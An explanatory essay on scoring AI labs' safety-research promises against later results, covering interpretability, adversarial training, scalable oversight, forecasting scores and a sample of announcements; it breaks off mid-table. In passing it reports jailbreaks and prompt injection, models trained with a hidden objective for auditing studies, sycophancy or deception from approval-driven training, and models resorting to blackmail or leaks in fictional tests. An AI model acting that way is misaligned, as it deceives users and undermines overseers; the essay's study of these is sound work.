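# Checking the Safety Promises in AI Research Announcements Against What Happened Later

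## What a safety promise is, and the research it comes from

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through misuse or through their own faults. Much of it comes from the companies that build the largest systems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. A company that announces such a paper tends to explain what the work is good for, often in a sentence like "we hope this will help auditors find hidden flaws".

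That sentence is a forecast that auditors will one day use the method and find flaws they would otherwise have missed, though a reader can easily take it for politeness. "We hope" makes the forecast less confident, but it is still a statement about the future that will turn out to be true or false.

A safety promise is a statement in a research announcement that the work will, or may, make AI systems safer. The definition includes "may" because careful researchers hedge, and omitting it would leave out many of their forecasts. The term excludes a company's pledges about its own conduct, such as testing every model before release, because keeping them is largely up to the company. Whether a safety promise comes true depends on whether the method works and on what other people do with it.

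The closest concept in the literature to a safety promise is the "social claim", a term that Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) use in *Dead Zone of Accountability* for statements in machine learning papers about the social benefits or practical powers of a new method. They argue that such claims bring in money and influence, that the methods often fail to deliver what was claimed, and that nobody is held accountable when this happens. One of their examples is facial recognition, which researchers had advertised as convenient and close to human performance, and which led to the false arrest of Robert Williams. Of 100 influential machine learning papers examined in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), 71% did not mention any societal need or impact, and only 3% made a rigorous attempt to connect the research to one. A safety paper can hardly leave this out, because a benefit to society is the reason for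 doing the work.

Announcements mix three kinds of claim that need different evidence. Suppose researchers plant a secret bad habit in a test model and then expose it with a new tool. The finding is that the tool exposed the habit, and anyone with the same model and tool can repeat the experiment. The announcement may add that auditors can use the tool on today's products. This is a claim of present use, and checking it requires trying the tool on a real product, preferably alongside cheaper methods. The announcement may also say that such tools will one day show whether a very capable system is deceiving its makers. This is a claim of future benefit, which can't be checked yet. Safety promises are claims of present use and future benefit. The finding is the evidence offered for them, so if it turns out to be wrong, the promise usually fails too.

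Unlike blog posts for the public, papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, have to pass a checklist that asks authors to distinguish findings from ambitions. The checklist, reproduced in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), permits "aspirational goals as motivation" if authors make clear that they have not attained them.

Promises also differ in how much they commit anyone to. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, rate proposed uses of research on two scales. Concreteness is how exactly a paper specifies the action someone should take; their example of a vague proposal is "could inform safety research". Validation is how well anyone has tested that action. Even an untested proposal can later be proved wrong if it is exact, but it is hard to imagine an outcome that would disprove "could inform safety research".

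Three research areas account for most of the published papers counted by Delaney and colleagues. Better ways of using human feedback, including scalable oversight, made up 39% of the papers, interpretability 24%, and robustness, which includes adversarial training, 13%. Robustness may make up a larger share of the research actually done, since companies may leave some of it unpublished to avoid informing attackers about their defences.

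### Interpretability

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units arranged in layers that pass numbers to one another. Developers design the training process, but the network learns its own way of doing the task. The long list of numbers in a layer for a given text is called the layer's activations. Interpretability researchers try to explain the model's behaviour from these internal workings.

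Single units are poor guides because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has units if each concept is a pattern across many units and only a few concepts are present at a time. Researchers call such a pattern a feature, although Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no satisfying formal definition of one.

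A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that separates the features. It turns the activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f. A common version is trained to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term measures the rebuilding error, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The features are not chosen in advance. People or other models label each one afterwards by reading the texts that activate it. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found features this way for unsafe code, deception and power-seeking, and could change the model's behaviour by turning features up or down, a technique known as steering. However, the rebuilding loses some information. When researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features, it predicted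 text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A linear probe looks for a concept that researchers have chosen in advance. They collect examples with and without the property, such as honest and deceptive answers, record the model's activations x, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for one group and low for the other. This takes little enough compute to run on every answer a model gives. But a probe can find only what researchers thought to look for, and it detects correlation, so one trained on deception may also respond when the model merely reads about deception. Sharkey and colleagues think this is acceptable in a monitor, since one that flags both cases still catches actual deception. Some researchers go further and trace circuits, the chains of components through which a network carries out a particular task.

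Interpretability could help prevent harm by revealing problems that ordinary question-and-answer testing would miss, either when an auditor examines a model before release or when a monitor tracks its activations during use. These checks help only if someone acts on the results by retraining the model, blocking the answer or postponing the release. Steering and editing skip the inspection and change the model's workings directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) places interpretability under verification, meaning checks on whether a finished system does what its makers specified. The most ambitious hope, "enumerative safety", is to list all of a model's components and show that none of them serves a dangerous purpose. That would take a far more complete decomposition than present tools provide.

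### Adversarial training

Casper and Mindermann define a robust system as one that behaves as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including when it receives inputs designed to make it fail. For chatbots, the familiar example of such an input is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In adversarial training, attackers, either people (a "red team") or a program, search for inputs that make the model fail. The developer trains the model on these inputs, each paired with the response it should have given, then has the attackers try again.

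In adversarial training, the developer looks for model settings θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x′), where L measures how badly the model does and the maximum is taken over every altered input x′ that an attacker could make from an ordinary input x. For image recognition, the developer can define that set of altered inputs, for example as all pictures that differ from the original by less than some small amount per pixel. Defining the set is much harder for language because nobody can list all the ways to phrase a harmful request, so the training covers the attacks that somebody found. Latent adversarial training is one response to this problem. Researchers disturb the model's internal activations instead of its input, hoping to prepare it for failures that no one has yet triggered.

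The method is meant to reduce harm by making attacks succeed less often, so that misuse takes more time and skill and some people give up. The model should also cope better with odd but innocent inputs. All of this depends on whether resistance carries over to new attacks. Casper and Mindermann call the method "a standard but flawed defense": developers have made their safeguards much harder to break, but attackers still break them. A promise that the method will make misuse harder is therefore much more likely to hold than a promise that it will stop misuse.

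Two related defences, content filters and machine unlearning, often appear alongside it. A content filter is a separate check that screens a model's inputs and outputs. Machine unlearning is training that suppresses dangerous knowledge, such as how to work with biological hazards, so that a successful attacker can extract less.

### Scalable oversight

People can correct a model only where they can tell good work from bad. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the search for protocols that let a weaker party, either a person or another system, reliably supervise a stronger system.

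The research starts with training on human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean even odds, and a wider gap makes raters more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This is effective and made chatbots far more useful as products, but it rewards whatever pleases the rater. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training models too hard for human approval can make them deceptive or sycophantic (inclined to flatter). Some developers replace part of the human judgement with an AI that grades answers against written principles, as in Anthropic's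 Constitutional AI.

Other proposals try to strengthen the judge. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Experimenters often compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser. A simpler method is AI critiques, in which a model lists the flaws in a piece of work for a person to read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which critiques helped people spot errors in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. In recursive reward modelling, models trained on human judgements help judge more capable models at each stage. In iterated amplification, a person works with many copies of a trusted model, a new model learns to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats. Process reward models grade each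 step of a solution, which suits mathematics because individual steps can often be checked.

In work on weak-to-strong generalization, researchers keep the supervisor weak and test how much that matters. They train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and check whether the strong model outperforms it. The weaker model stands in for people who will one day supervise systems more capable than themselves.

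For any of these methods to deliver its hoped-for benefit, the help must make the judge's verdicts more accurate, the better verdicts must improve training, and the trained model must then behave well on work that no person could have checked unaided. Experiments usually test the first of these steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little validation at scale, and says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and process reward models for use with agents (AI systems that act on their own).

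### Who relies on the promises

A promise has effects long before anyone can check it. Nerlich (2017), explaining how scholars of science use the word, says that describing a future prompts people to act, for instance by investing, and so brings that future closer. Insiders may discount a paper's closing sentences, but Kou and colleagues point out that experienced readers are only part of the audience. Less experienced readers may also be more confident. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans and drew on an older idea called the certainty trough, which holds that people who only use knowledge feel surer of it than the people who produce it and see its uncertainties up close. Scientists can also be cautious in the laboratory but certain when they are raising money.

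Funders have to choose between research areas years before there are any results. If they believe overly optimistic promises, they pay for methods that are never used in a real system, and other work goes unfunded. Too much scepticism also does harm. Delaney and colleagues advise funders to often back "moonshots", projects that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they succeeded. A project with a one-in-twenty chance of success can be an excellent bet, provided that the funder knows the odds and has not budgeted as if they were one in two.

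Policymakers risk basing a rule on a tool that does not work. One proposal would forbid deploying AI systems without guarantees, perhaps from interpretability, that they do not behave deceptively. If interpretability cannot provide those guarantees, the rule would either block every system or, worse, let one through on false assurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the limited evidence on how well safeguards perform in real use as a key challenge for policymakers. But a government that dismissed all such research would lose protection it could have had. Casper and Mindermann judge that established methods would probably have prevented some recent incidents.

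Researchers commit years of work when they choose a field. An inflated promise can draw them into a crowded area where they achieve little. A field that everyone has dismissed loses the people who might have made it succeed. Brown and Michael observe that sceptical statements, like hopeful ones, help to bring about what they predict.

They also noticed that people tend to redefine their old expectations in retrospect to fit what happened. Without a record of what "help auditors find hidden flaws" meant at the start, people can count the promise as fulfilled as soon as one auditor has tried the tool.

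## How to score a promise

On 1 March 2024, an imaginary lab announced a tool for inspecting language models through sparse autoencoder features and wrote, "we hope this will help auditors find hidden flaws". Whether the promise came true depends on what counts as helping, who counts as an auditor and how long the lab gets. Scoring takes seven steps, most of which are meant to make the scorer settle those points before seeing the result.

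### From a vague sentence to a verdict

The scorer first uses a written rule to choose which promises to score. A list drawn from memory will include too few ordinary announcements, because people remember the ones that led to something famous or failed embarrassingly. The rule might cover every research announcement that three named labs posted between two dates, and select from each the first sentence that states a benefit for safety. Nobody should look up later results while applying the rule. The imaginary announcement is included because of its date and publisher, regardless of what happened to the tool.

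The second step is to copy the promise word for word, including its hedges, along with its date and the sentences around it. A paraphrase such as "the lab's tool finds hidden flaws" drops "we hope" and "help", and turns a claim of future benefit into a claim of present use. Each promise in an announcement gets its own entry.

Third, the scorer rewrites the sentence as a question that names a method, a task, a threshold, a date and a source. These are the resolution criteria. A suitable task already exists. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate. Borrowing that design, the question could be:

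*By 1 March 2026, will a public paper or system card report a blind test in which auditors with the lab's feature tool found a planted flaw at least 10 percentage points more often than auditors who had the same time and the same AI assistants but not the tool?*

The threshold is a margin over other auditors because a score alone can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The test's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, which would pass a threshold of 0.65 and beats five of the 21 models tested.

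The question should also specify which models count, because a tool may work on a small research model and fail on one used in a product. Resolution criteria need to state the model versions and the methods testers used to draw out a model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, proposes a reporting standard that covers both.

Someone also has to rule on doubtful cases. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued over whether to apply the clauses about timing strictly. One worried that a party to the underlying bet would admit to being wrong by the letter but claim to have been right in spirit. A scorer can avoid this by stating in advance that the wording decides and naming who will interpret it. The rules should also cover what happens if nobody runs the test. The answer to the question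 above would then be no, but the scorer should note that the tool went untested, to distinguish this from a failed test.

Rewriting a promise as a question with a threshold gives it a precision that the lab never offered. The tool would probably pass with a threshold of one percentage point and almost certainly fail with a threshold of fifty. The less concrete a promise is on Orgad and colleagues' scale, the more the verdict depends on who wrote the question. It helps if that person does not know the outcome, and if they write an easy version (say, "will any outside auditor report a real flaw found with the tool?") as well as the demanding one and publish both results. Some promises will still be too vague to score. The scorer should report how many, because the more concrete promises that remain may not be typical. A few labs have set goals with dates, which are much easier to rewrite as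 questions.

In the fourth step, two people code each promise independently, reading the question and the evidence and recording a verdict. They then report their agreement, usually as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder chooses each verdict. Suppose they judge 50 promises. Both answer yes to 10 and no to 30, and they split on the other 10, with each coder answering yes to five of those. They agree on 80% of the cases. But each answered yes to 15 of the 50, so they would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%, and κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The correction matters for safety promises because, if most of them fail, two careless coders who answer no to nearly everything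 will agree nearly all the time. The coders should calculate kappa before they discuss their differences. If one coder in the auditing example accepts a test in which the auditors knew there was a flaw to find, and the other doesn't, the question needs another clause.

The fifth step is to answer the four outcome questions. Suppose the tool has this history by March 2026. A second team has repeated the lab's experiment and got the same result, so the finding held up. In a blind test, auditors with the tool found the flaw in 12 of 20 models, and auditors who only questioned the models at length found it in 11. The margin of five percentage points is too small to count as beating a simpler method. The lab's latest system card lists the tool among its pre-release checks, so the lab used it on a deployed system. Nobody has reported a flaw that the tool caught and the lab then fixed, so there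 is no evidence of reduced harm.

A single verdict would hide most of this. Labs can adopt a tool that adds little, perhaps because it is cheap to run, so adoption does not show that the tool worked better than any alternative. A "no" on the last question means only that nobody has shown a benefit, though there may have been one.

The sixth issue is how much credit to give the announced work for later results. Suppose the lab had collected thousands of deceptive answers while building its tool, and another team used them to train a linear probe that did beat long questioning in a blind test. The answer to the second outcome question would become yes under lenient credit, which counts the probe, but stay no under strict credit, which doesn't. Lenient credit needs a limit, or nearly every method in a small field would count as derived from every earlier one. A reasonable limit is to count later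 work only if the team states that it took data, code or its central idea from the announced work.

The last step is to leave open any promise that can't be judged yet. Had the scorer given the lab until 2030, the auditing promise would still be open, and a promise about detecting deception in very capable systems can't be scored until such systems exist. A promise can come true at any time but can fail only at its deadline, so counting settled cases early can inflate the success rate. Suppose ten promises have a five-year deadline, and two come true in the first year and none after that. A scorer who counted only settled cases after one year would find a success rate of 100%, but the final rate would be 20%. The base rate should therefore include only promises whose deadline has passed, even if some of the others have already come true.

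### The Brier score and Casper's ten predictions

When a forecaster has stated probabilities, the outcomes can also show how good those probabilities were. The Brier score for N yes-or-no forecasts is

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

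On 5 May 2024 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder paper would contain. He did not expect much proof of practical use. The paper appeared later that month and described features for deception, unsafe code and power-seeking. Casper graded his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) and found that the first three had come true and the other seven had not.

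| What the paper would contain | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge whether features look coherent | 0.99 | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down | 0.95 | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 0.80 | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard low-cost methods | 0.20 | No | 0.0400 |
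| Running the model through the SAE removes abilities outside the SAE's training data | 0.20 | No | 0.0400 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 0.25 | No | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a new flaw absent from that data | 0.05 | No | 0.0025 |
| Using the SAE to detect anomalies without examples | 0.15 | No | 0.0225 |
| Latent adversarial training on the SAE's features | 0.10 | No | 0.0100 |
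| Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen by looking at features | 0.05 | No | 0.0025 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.2226, so Casper's Brier score is about 0.022. That is very good. Someone who knew that three of the ten would happen, but not which three, and gave each a 30% chance would have scored 0.21.

The score is good partly because some questions were easy. It was close to certain that Anthropic would have people look at features, and answering near-certain questions correctly lowers the average Brier score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) explains that a Brier score combines calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time) with accuracy. In its comparison of chat models on a general-knowledge test, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. Brier scores therefore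 compare forecasters fairly only if the forecasters answered the same questions.

Casper also scored the paper, giving it 1 − p points for each predicted thing it contained and −p for each it lacked. The total is the number of predictions that came true minus the sum of all the probabilities, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of expectations.

The Brier score measures how accurate Casper's predictions were, while the −0.74 compares the paper's results with what Casper expected. Suppose another forecaster had agreed with Casper on the first three predictions but given each of the other seven a 1% chance. That forecaster's Brier score would have been better, about 0.004, and the same paper would have scored +0.19 because less was expected of it. Neither the Brier score nor the paper's score measures how much the research improved safety.

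A score of −0.74 is also not much of a shortfall. If the ten events were independent, Casper's own probabilities imply about a one-in-three chance that none of the last seven would happen. The stronger part of the complaint is about which predictions failed. Casper had warned beforehand that the first three would not show that sparse autoencoders could compete with other techniques, and most of the other seven would have required such a comparison. The paper offered good evidence on whether features could be found in a large model, but almost none on whether they beat simpler methods.

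Readers of *EIS XIII* disagreed about how much this mattered. One thought the criticism was too strong, because it was important to learn whether the technique worked on large models, and independent researchers couldn't test that themselves, though they could run the missing experiments. Another compared the verdict to a share price, which can fall after a profitable quarter if investors had hoped for more. A third thought the paper had received more attention than it deserved, and suggested a test that would have been easy to score, which was to change the features for sycophancy and see whether the model's results on a sycophancy benchmark changed too.

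The most useful exchange for scoring began when a reader asked why Anthropic's steering experiments did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that the experiments had earned the paper its third point, but that the researchers had started from features they happened to find rather than a list of edits chosen beforehand, and had not compared the results with other ways of changing a model. The verdict on the sixth prediction depends on this reply. The prediction was originally about finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, with a remark that the fix would have to compete with screening the training data to be *useful*. In the grading, a fix had to be competitive to count at all. A coder who held to the opening words and accepted steering as a fix would have marked the prediction as true. Casper's Brier score would then be 0.072 and the paper's score would rise to +0.26, so this one disputed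 verdict decides whether the paper beat expectations.

Traders then bet play money on the list in a Manifold market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The market covered work by anyone up to 26 May 2025, on a model at least roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Three of the ten had already happened, so a yes required at least five of the other seven. At one point traders put the chance at 16%. After the deadline, the market's creator presumed the answer was no, invited objections, and settled it as no on 2 June.

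The result fits the view that practical uses were slow to arrive, but it is weak evidence. The final tally could have been anything from three to seven, and a year with seven would have been impressive. The market had few traders, and no one had specified what evidence would settle each item. Ten separate questions would have been much more informative. They would also have needed deadlines, which the market had and Casper's original list lacked. Casper later made new predictions about the next such paper from any of three labs. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "next paper" depends on how much work a team decides to put into one publication, and recommended calendar deadlines.

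### Separating the method from the model

A promise can also appear to come true for the wrong reason. Suppose a lab announces a safety method, releases a new model that uses it, and reports a better safety score. The new model will usually be more capable as well, and a more capable model may interpret the test questions more accurately, so the score might have improved even if the method contributed nothing.

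Ren and colleagues measured how often safety tests leave room for this mistake. They call the result "safetywashing", which means presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, in a table B with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1, then calculated the first principal component, PC₁, the set of weights on the benchmarks that spreads the models out the most. A model's capability score is its row of B multiplied by those weights. This score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

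Ren and colleagues next ranked the same models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer model. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

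| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (used in oversight experiments) | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| GPQA (used in oversight experiments) | Correct answers to graduate science questions | 77.7% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ANLI | Solving language problems that fooled older models | 81.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the attack | −31.4% |
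| GCG | Resisting attack text that a program has optimised | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, but the pattern differs between research areas. If a lab promises that adversarial training will make jailbreaks harder, and its next model resists them better, general capability is not an obvious rival explanation, since more capable models in this sample did slightly worse. General capability is an obvious rival explanation if the lab cites a better score on ANLI. The table omits interpretability because the area had no well-established benchmarks.

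Scalable oversight looks worst, though the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers use GPQA and QuALITY, two sets of hard questions, to test debate and similar methods. Capable models' good results on these questions are little evidence of whether debate helps a weak judge. An experimenter can test that by keeping the models fixed and comparing the judge's accuracy with and without the debate. Ren and colleagues know of this remedy but do not trust it. They say researchers have often ignored or dropped such norms once a benchmark became popular, so they prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design. Their correlations also can't establish causes, because the companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability itself made no difference.

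Later studies mostly support the warning, but also complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation to capability was negative. BBQ, a popular test of bias, describes two people going to the gym, for example, and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model can get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests.

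They also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. A promise to "reduce bias" could come true on one test and fail on another, so the resolution criteria have to name the test. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more innocent ones, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. For adversarial training, the criteria should therefore also name a test that measures how often the model refuses innocent requests.

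The link between safety and capability is less stable for AI agents. Wang and colleagues combined two knowledge tests into a measure of capability. Models that scored higher on it completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1). Among 21 models, higher scorers were also more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour), but this correlation shrank to −0.16 with 40 models. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks (−0.64) was based on seven models and disappeared when the researchers had 18. Small samples of models can produce strong correlations by chance, so attributing a safety gain to capability on such evidence may be as mistaken as a lab's claim that its method caused the gain.

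Greater capability can also hide a safety method's success. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found preliminary signs in several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. A safety method could therefore work well while raw safety scores got worse from one model to the next. Comparing the same model with and without the method guards against both errors. For the same reason, both groups in the auditing question get the same AI assistants. Auditors have much better assistants in 2026 than they had in 2024, and without that condition the feature tool would get credit for the improvement.

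### Objections to scoring hopes

Some researchers will feel misread if their hopes are scored as forecasts. They may argue that people can sincerely hope for things they consider unlikely, and that "We hope this will help auditors" explains why the team did the work. Grading such statements would teach researchers not to state their motives, and readers would learn less.

These sentences are still worth scoring because other people use them as forecasts. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, and a letter to President Biden with several well-known signatories contained the same claim. Casper thought that the way Anthropic presented its interpretability research had contributed to such misunderstandings. Several readers objected that Anthropic had always been clear that much remained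 to be done, and that the firm alone was responsible for its false statement. They have a point about blame. But the episode shows that legislators can be told a problem is solved when the researchers claimed only progress, and a public record of whether earlier hopes came true would have made the claim easier to rebut. It is also fair to count a lab's failed hopes if the lab takes credit for the ones that came true.

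The objection holds against Brier scores, which require stated probabilities. If a lab never gave a probability, any number a critic supplies for it partly reflects the critic's own judgment. A critic can count how many hopes came true without assigning probabilities or accusing anyone of lying.

Another objection, drawn from basic research, is that scoring rewards modest, predictable work and could eventually drive out the work that matters most. Newton could not have listed the uses of mechanics before he had worked out the theory, and he might have chosen something duller if he had restricted himself to projects with a use he could name and a ten-year deadline.

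The procedure scores only promises that somebody made, so it gives no score to a team that announces a discovery about neural networks without naming a use. Naming a use brings attention and funding, so it is reasonable to check the claim. Lenient credit answers much of the objection, because it counts benefits that came through a later method nobody foresaw. Exploratory work can also be tested afterwards. Some interpretability researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period and then look for any objective task on which their insight helps, even one they choose at the end.

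If basic research typically takes twenty years to produce a benefit, scorers who use a two-year deadline will record repeated failures and miss the eventual success. Longer deadlines reduce that error, but the results then arrive after funders and policymakers have made their decisions. Scorers can't remove this trade-off, but they can report results at more than one deadline and avoid treating "not within two years" as "never".

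### What "may" is worth

Some scorers will want a Brier score for promises anyway, for example to check whether a lab's confident statements come true more often than its cautious ones. They then have to turn words into probabilities. A word like "may" has no fixed probability, and the number they choose for it greatly affects the score.

In the imaginary history above, the auditing tool failed to beat simpler methods. If "we hope this will help" meant a 30% chance that the tool would beat them, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.09. If it meant 60%, the squared gap is 0.36, four times as large for the same sentence and outcome.

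The problem does not go away with more promises. If a share b of them come true and the scorer reads every hedge as the probability p, the Brier score is

(p − b)² + b(1 − b)

Suppose a lab makes ten promises with "may" and two come true. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.17 if the scorer reads "may" as 30% and 0.32 if the scorer reads it as 60%. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so whether the lab does better than that depends on how the scorer reads "may". If the lab had written "will" throughout and the scorer had read that as 90%, the score would be 0.65.

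The formula also shows why a lab risks little by hedging a single promise. "May help" is compatible with any outcome, so one failure can't refute it. But if only two of fifty such promises come true, "may" has in practice meant about 4%, and a reader who took it to mean an even chance was badly misled, whatever the lab intended.

A scorer who converts hedges into probabilities should choose the numbers before looking at outcomes, use the same ones for every lab, and publish results for both a low and a high reading of each hedge. If the ranking of the labs changes between the two readings, the evidence does not support a ranking. Researchers could make this conversion unnecessary by stating the probability themselves, as Casper did.

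## What the announcements promised

Labs usually announce safety research in a post on their own website that summarises the paper. One can check how exact the promises in a set of these posts are by recording who each promise was supposed to benefit, when, by what measure, and how much it was hedged.

The initial set contained eighteen announcements from 2017 to 2025, six for each of three research areas. The six on scalable oversight were excluded because their pages were unavailable. They covered learning from human preferences (2017), debate and iterated amplification (both 2018), Constitutional AI (2022), weak-to-strong generalization (2023) and CriticGPT (2024), a model that looks for mistakes in ChatGPT's code. All the counts below cover the remaining twelve, six on interpretability and six on adversarial training and closely related defences.

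### How the sample compares with the field

The sample is hand-picked and doesn't follow the previous section's recommendation to use a written selection rule. It consists of well-known announcements, all but one from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so it probably contains too few methods that everyone forgot.

Without scalable oversight, the sample lacks part of the largest category in the survey by Delaney and colleagues, which is research on better ways of using human feedback. Interpretability and adversarial training have equal shares of the sample, although the companies published about twice as many papers on interpretability as on robustness. The survey also covers about 20 papers on other approaches, none of which are in the sample.

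At most six of the twelve announcements overlap with the survey, because the others came out outside the period it covered or, in one case, from an organisation it did not cover. The survey also counted papers whether or not a company had promoted them. Companies presumably write posts about the results they are proudest of, so promises in the closing paragraphs of unpromoted papers may have turned out worse than those in the sample.

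Two later releases outside the sample matter for lenient credit. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is the successor to a set of tools in the sample, and OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced new training data for a defence in the sample.

### The twelve promises

The oldest of the six interpretability announcements is from March 2019, when OpenAI and Google released activation atlases, maps of the visual concepts that an image-recognition network responds to. The other five are about language models. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons, or single units, of the much older GPT-2. Later that year Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which researchers split a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features. In May 2024 Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* reported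 millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's products. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* followed about two weeks later with 16 million features. The last announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), was a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for two of the company's open models.

The announcements on adversarial training also begin in 2019. DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) described ways to search for a system's worst failures, train the system to have fewer of them, and prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) introduced a score for how well an image classifier withstands kinds of attack it was not trained on. In 2022 Redwood Research, a non-profit safety lab, announced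 a filter that blocks any story continuation in which somebody gets hurt, with an accompanying paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022).

The three most recent announcements are about prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) presented a way to train models to prioritize a developer's instructions over a user's, and both over anything found on the web. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describe how each company used an automated attacker against its own product and trained the model on the attacks that worked. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the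 user.

The table quotes one promise from each announcement. The timing and hedge columns give the lab's own words where it used any.

| Announcement | Wording | Who was to benefit | Timing | Measure | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google, activation atlases, 2019 | "will let us identify weaknesses and investigate failures" | People who audit or deploy neural networks | None | None | None |
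| OpenAI, explaining neurons, 2023 | "detect alignment and safety problems before and after deployment" | OpenAI, for its largest models | "Eventually" | None | "We want to" |
| Anthropic, *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | "monitor and steer model behavior from the inside" | Businesses and society | "Eventually" | None | "We hope" |
| Anthropic, *Mapping the Mind*, 2024 | "could, in future, help us make AI models safer" | Anthropic and other developers | "In future" | None | "Could" |
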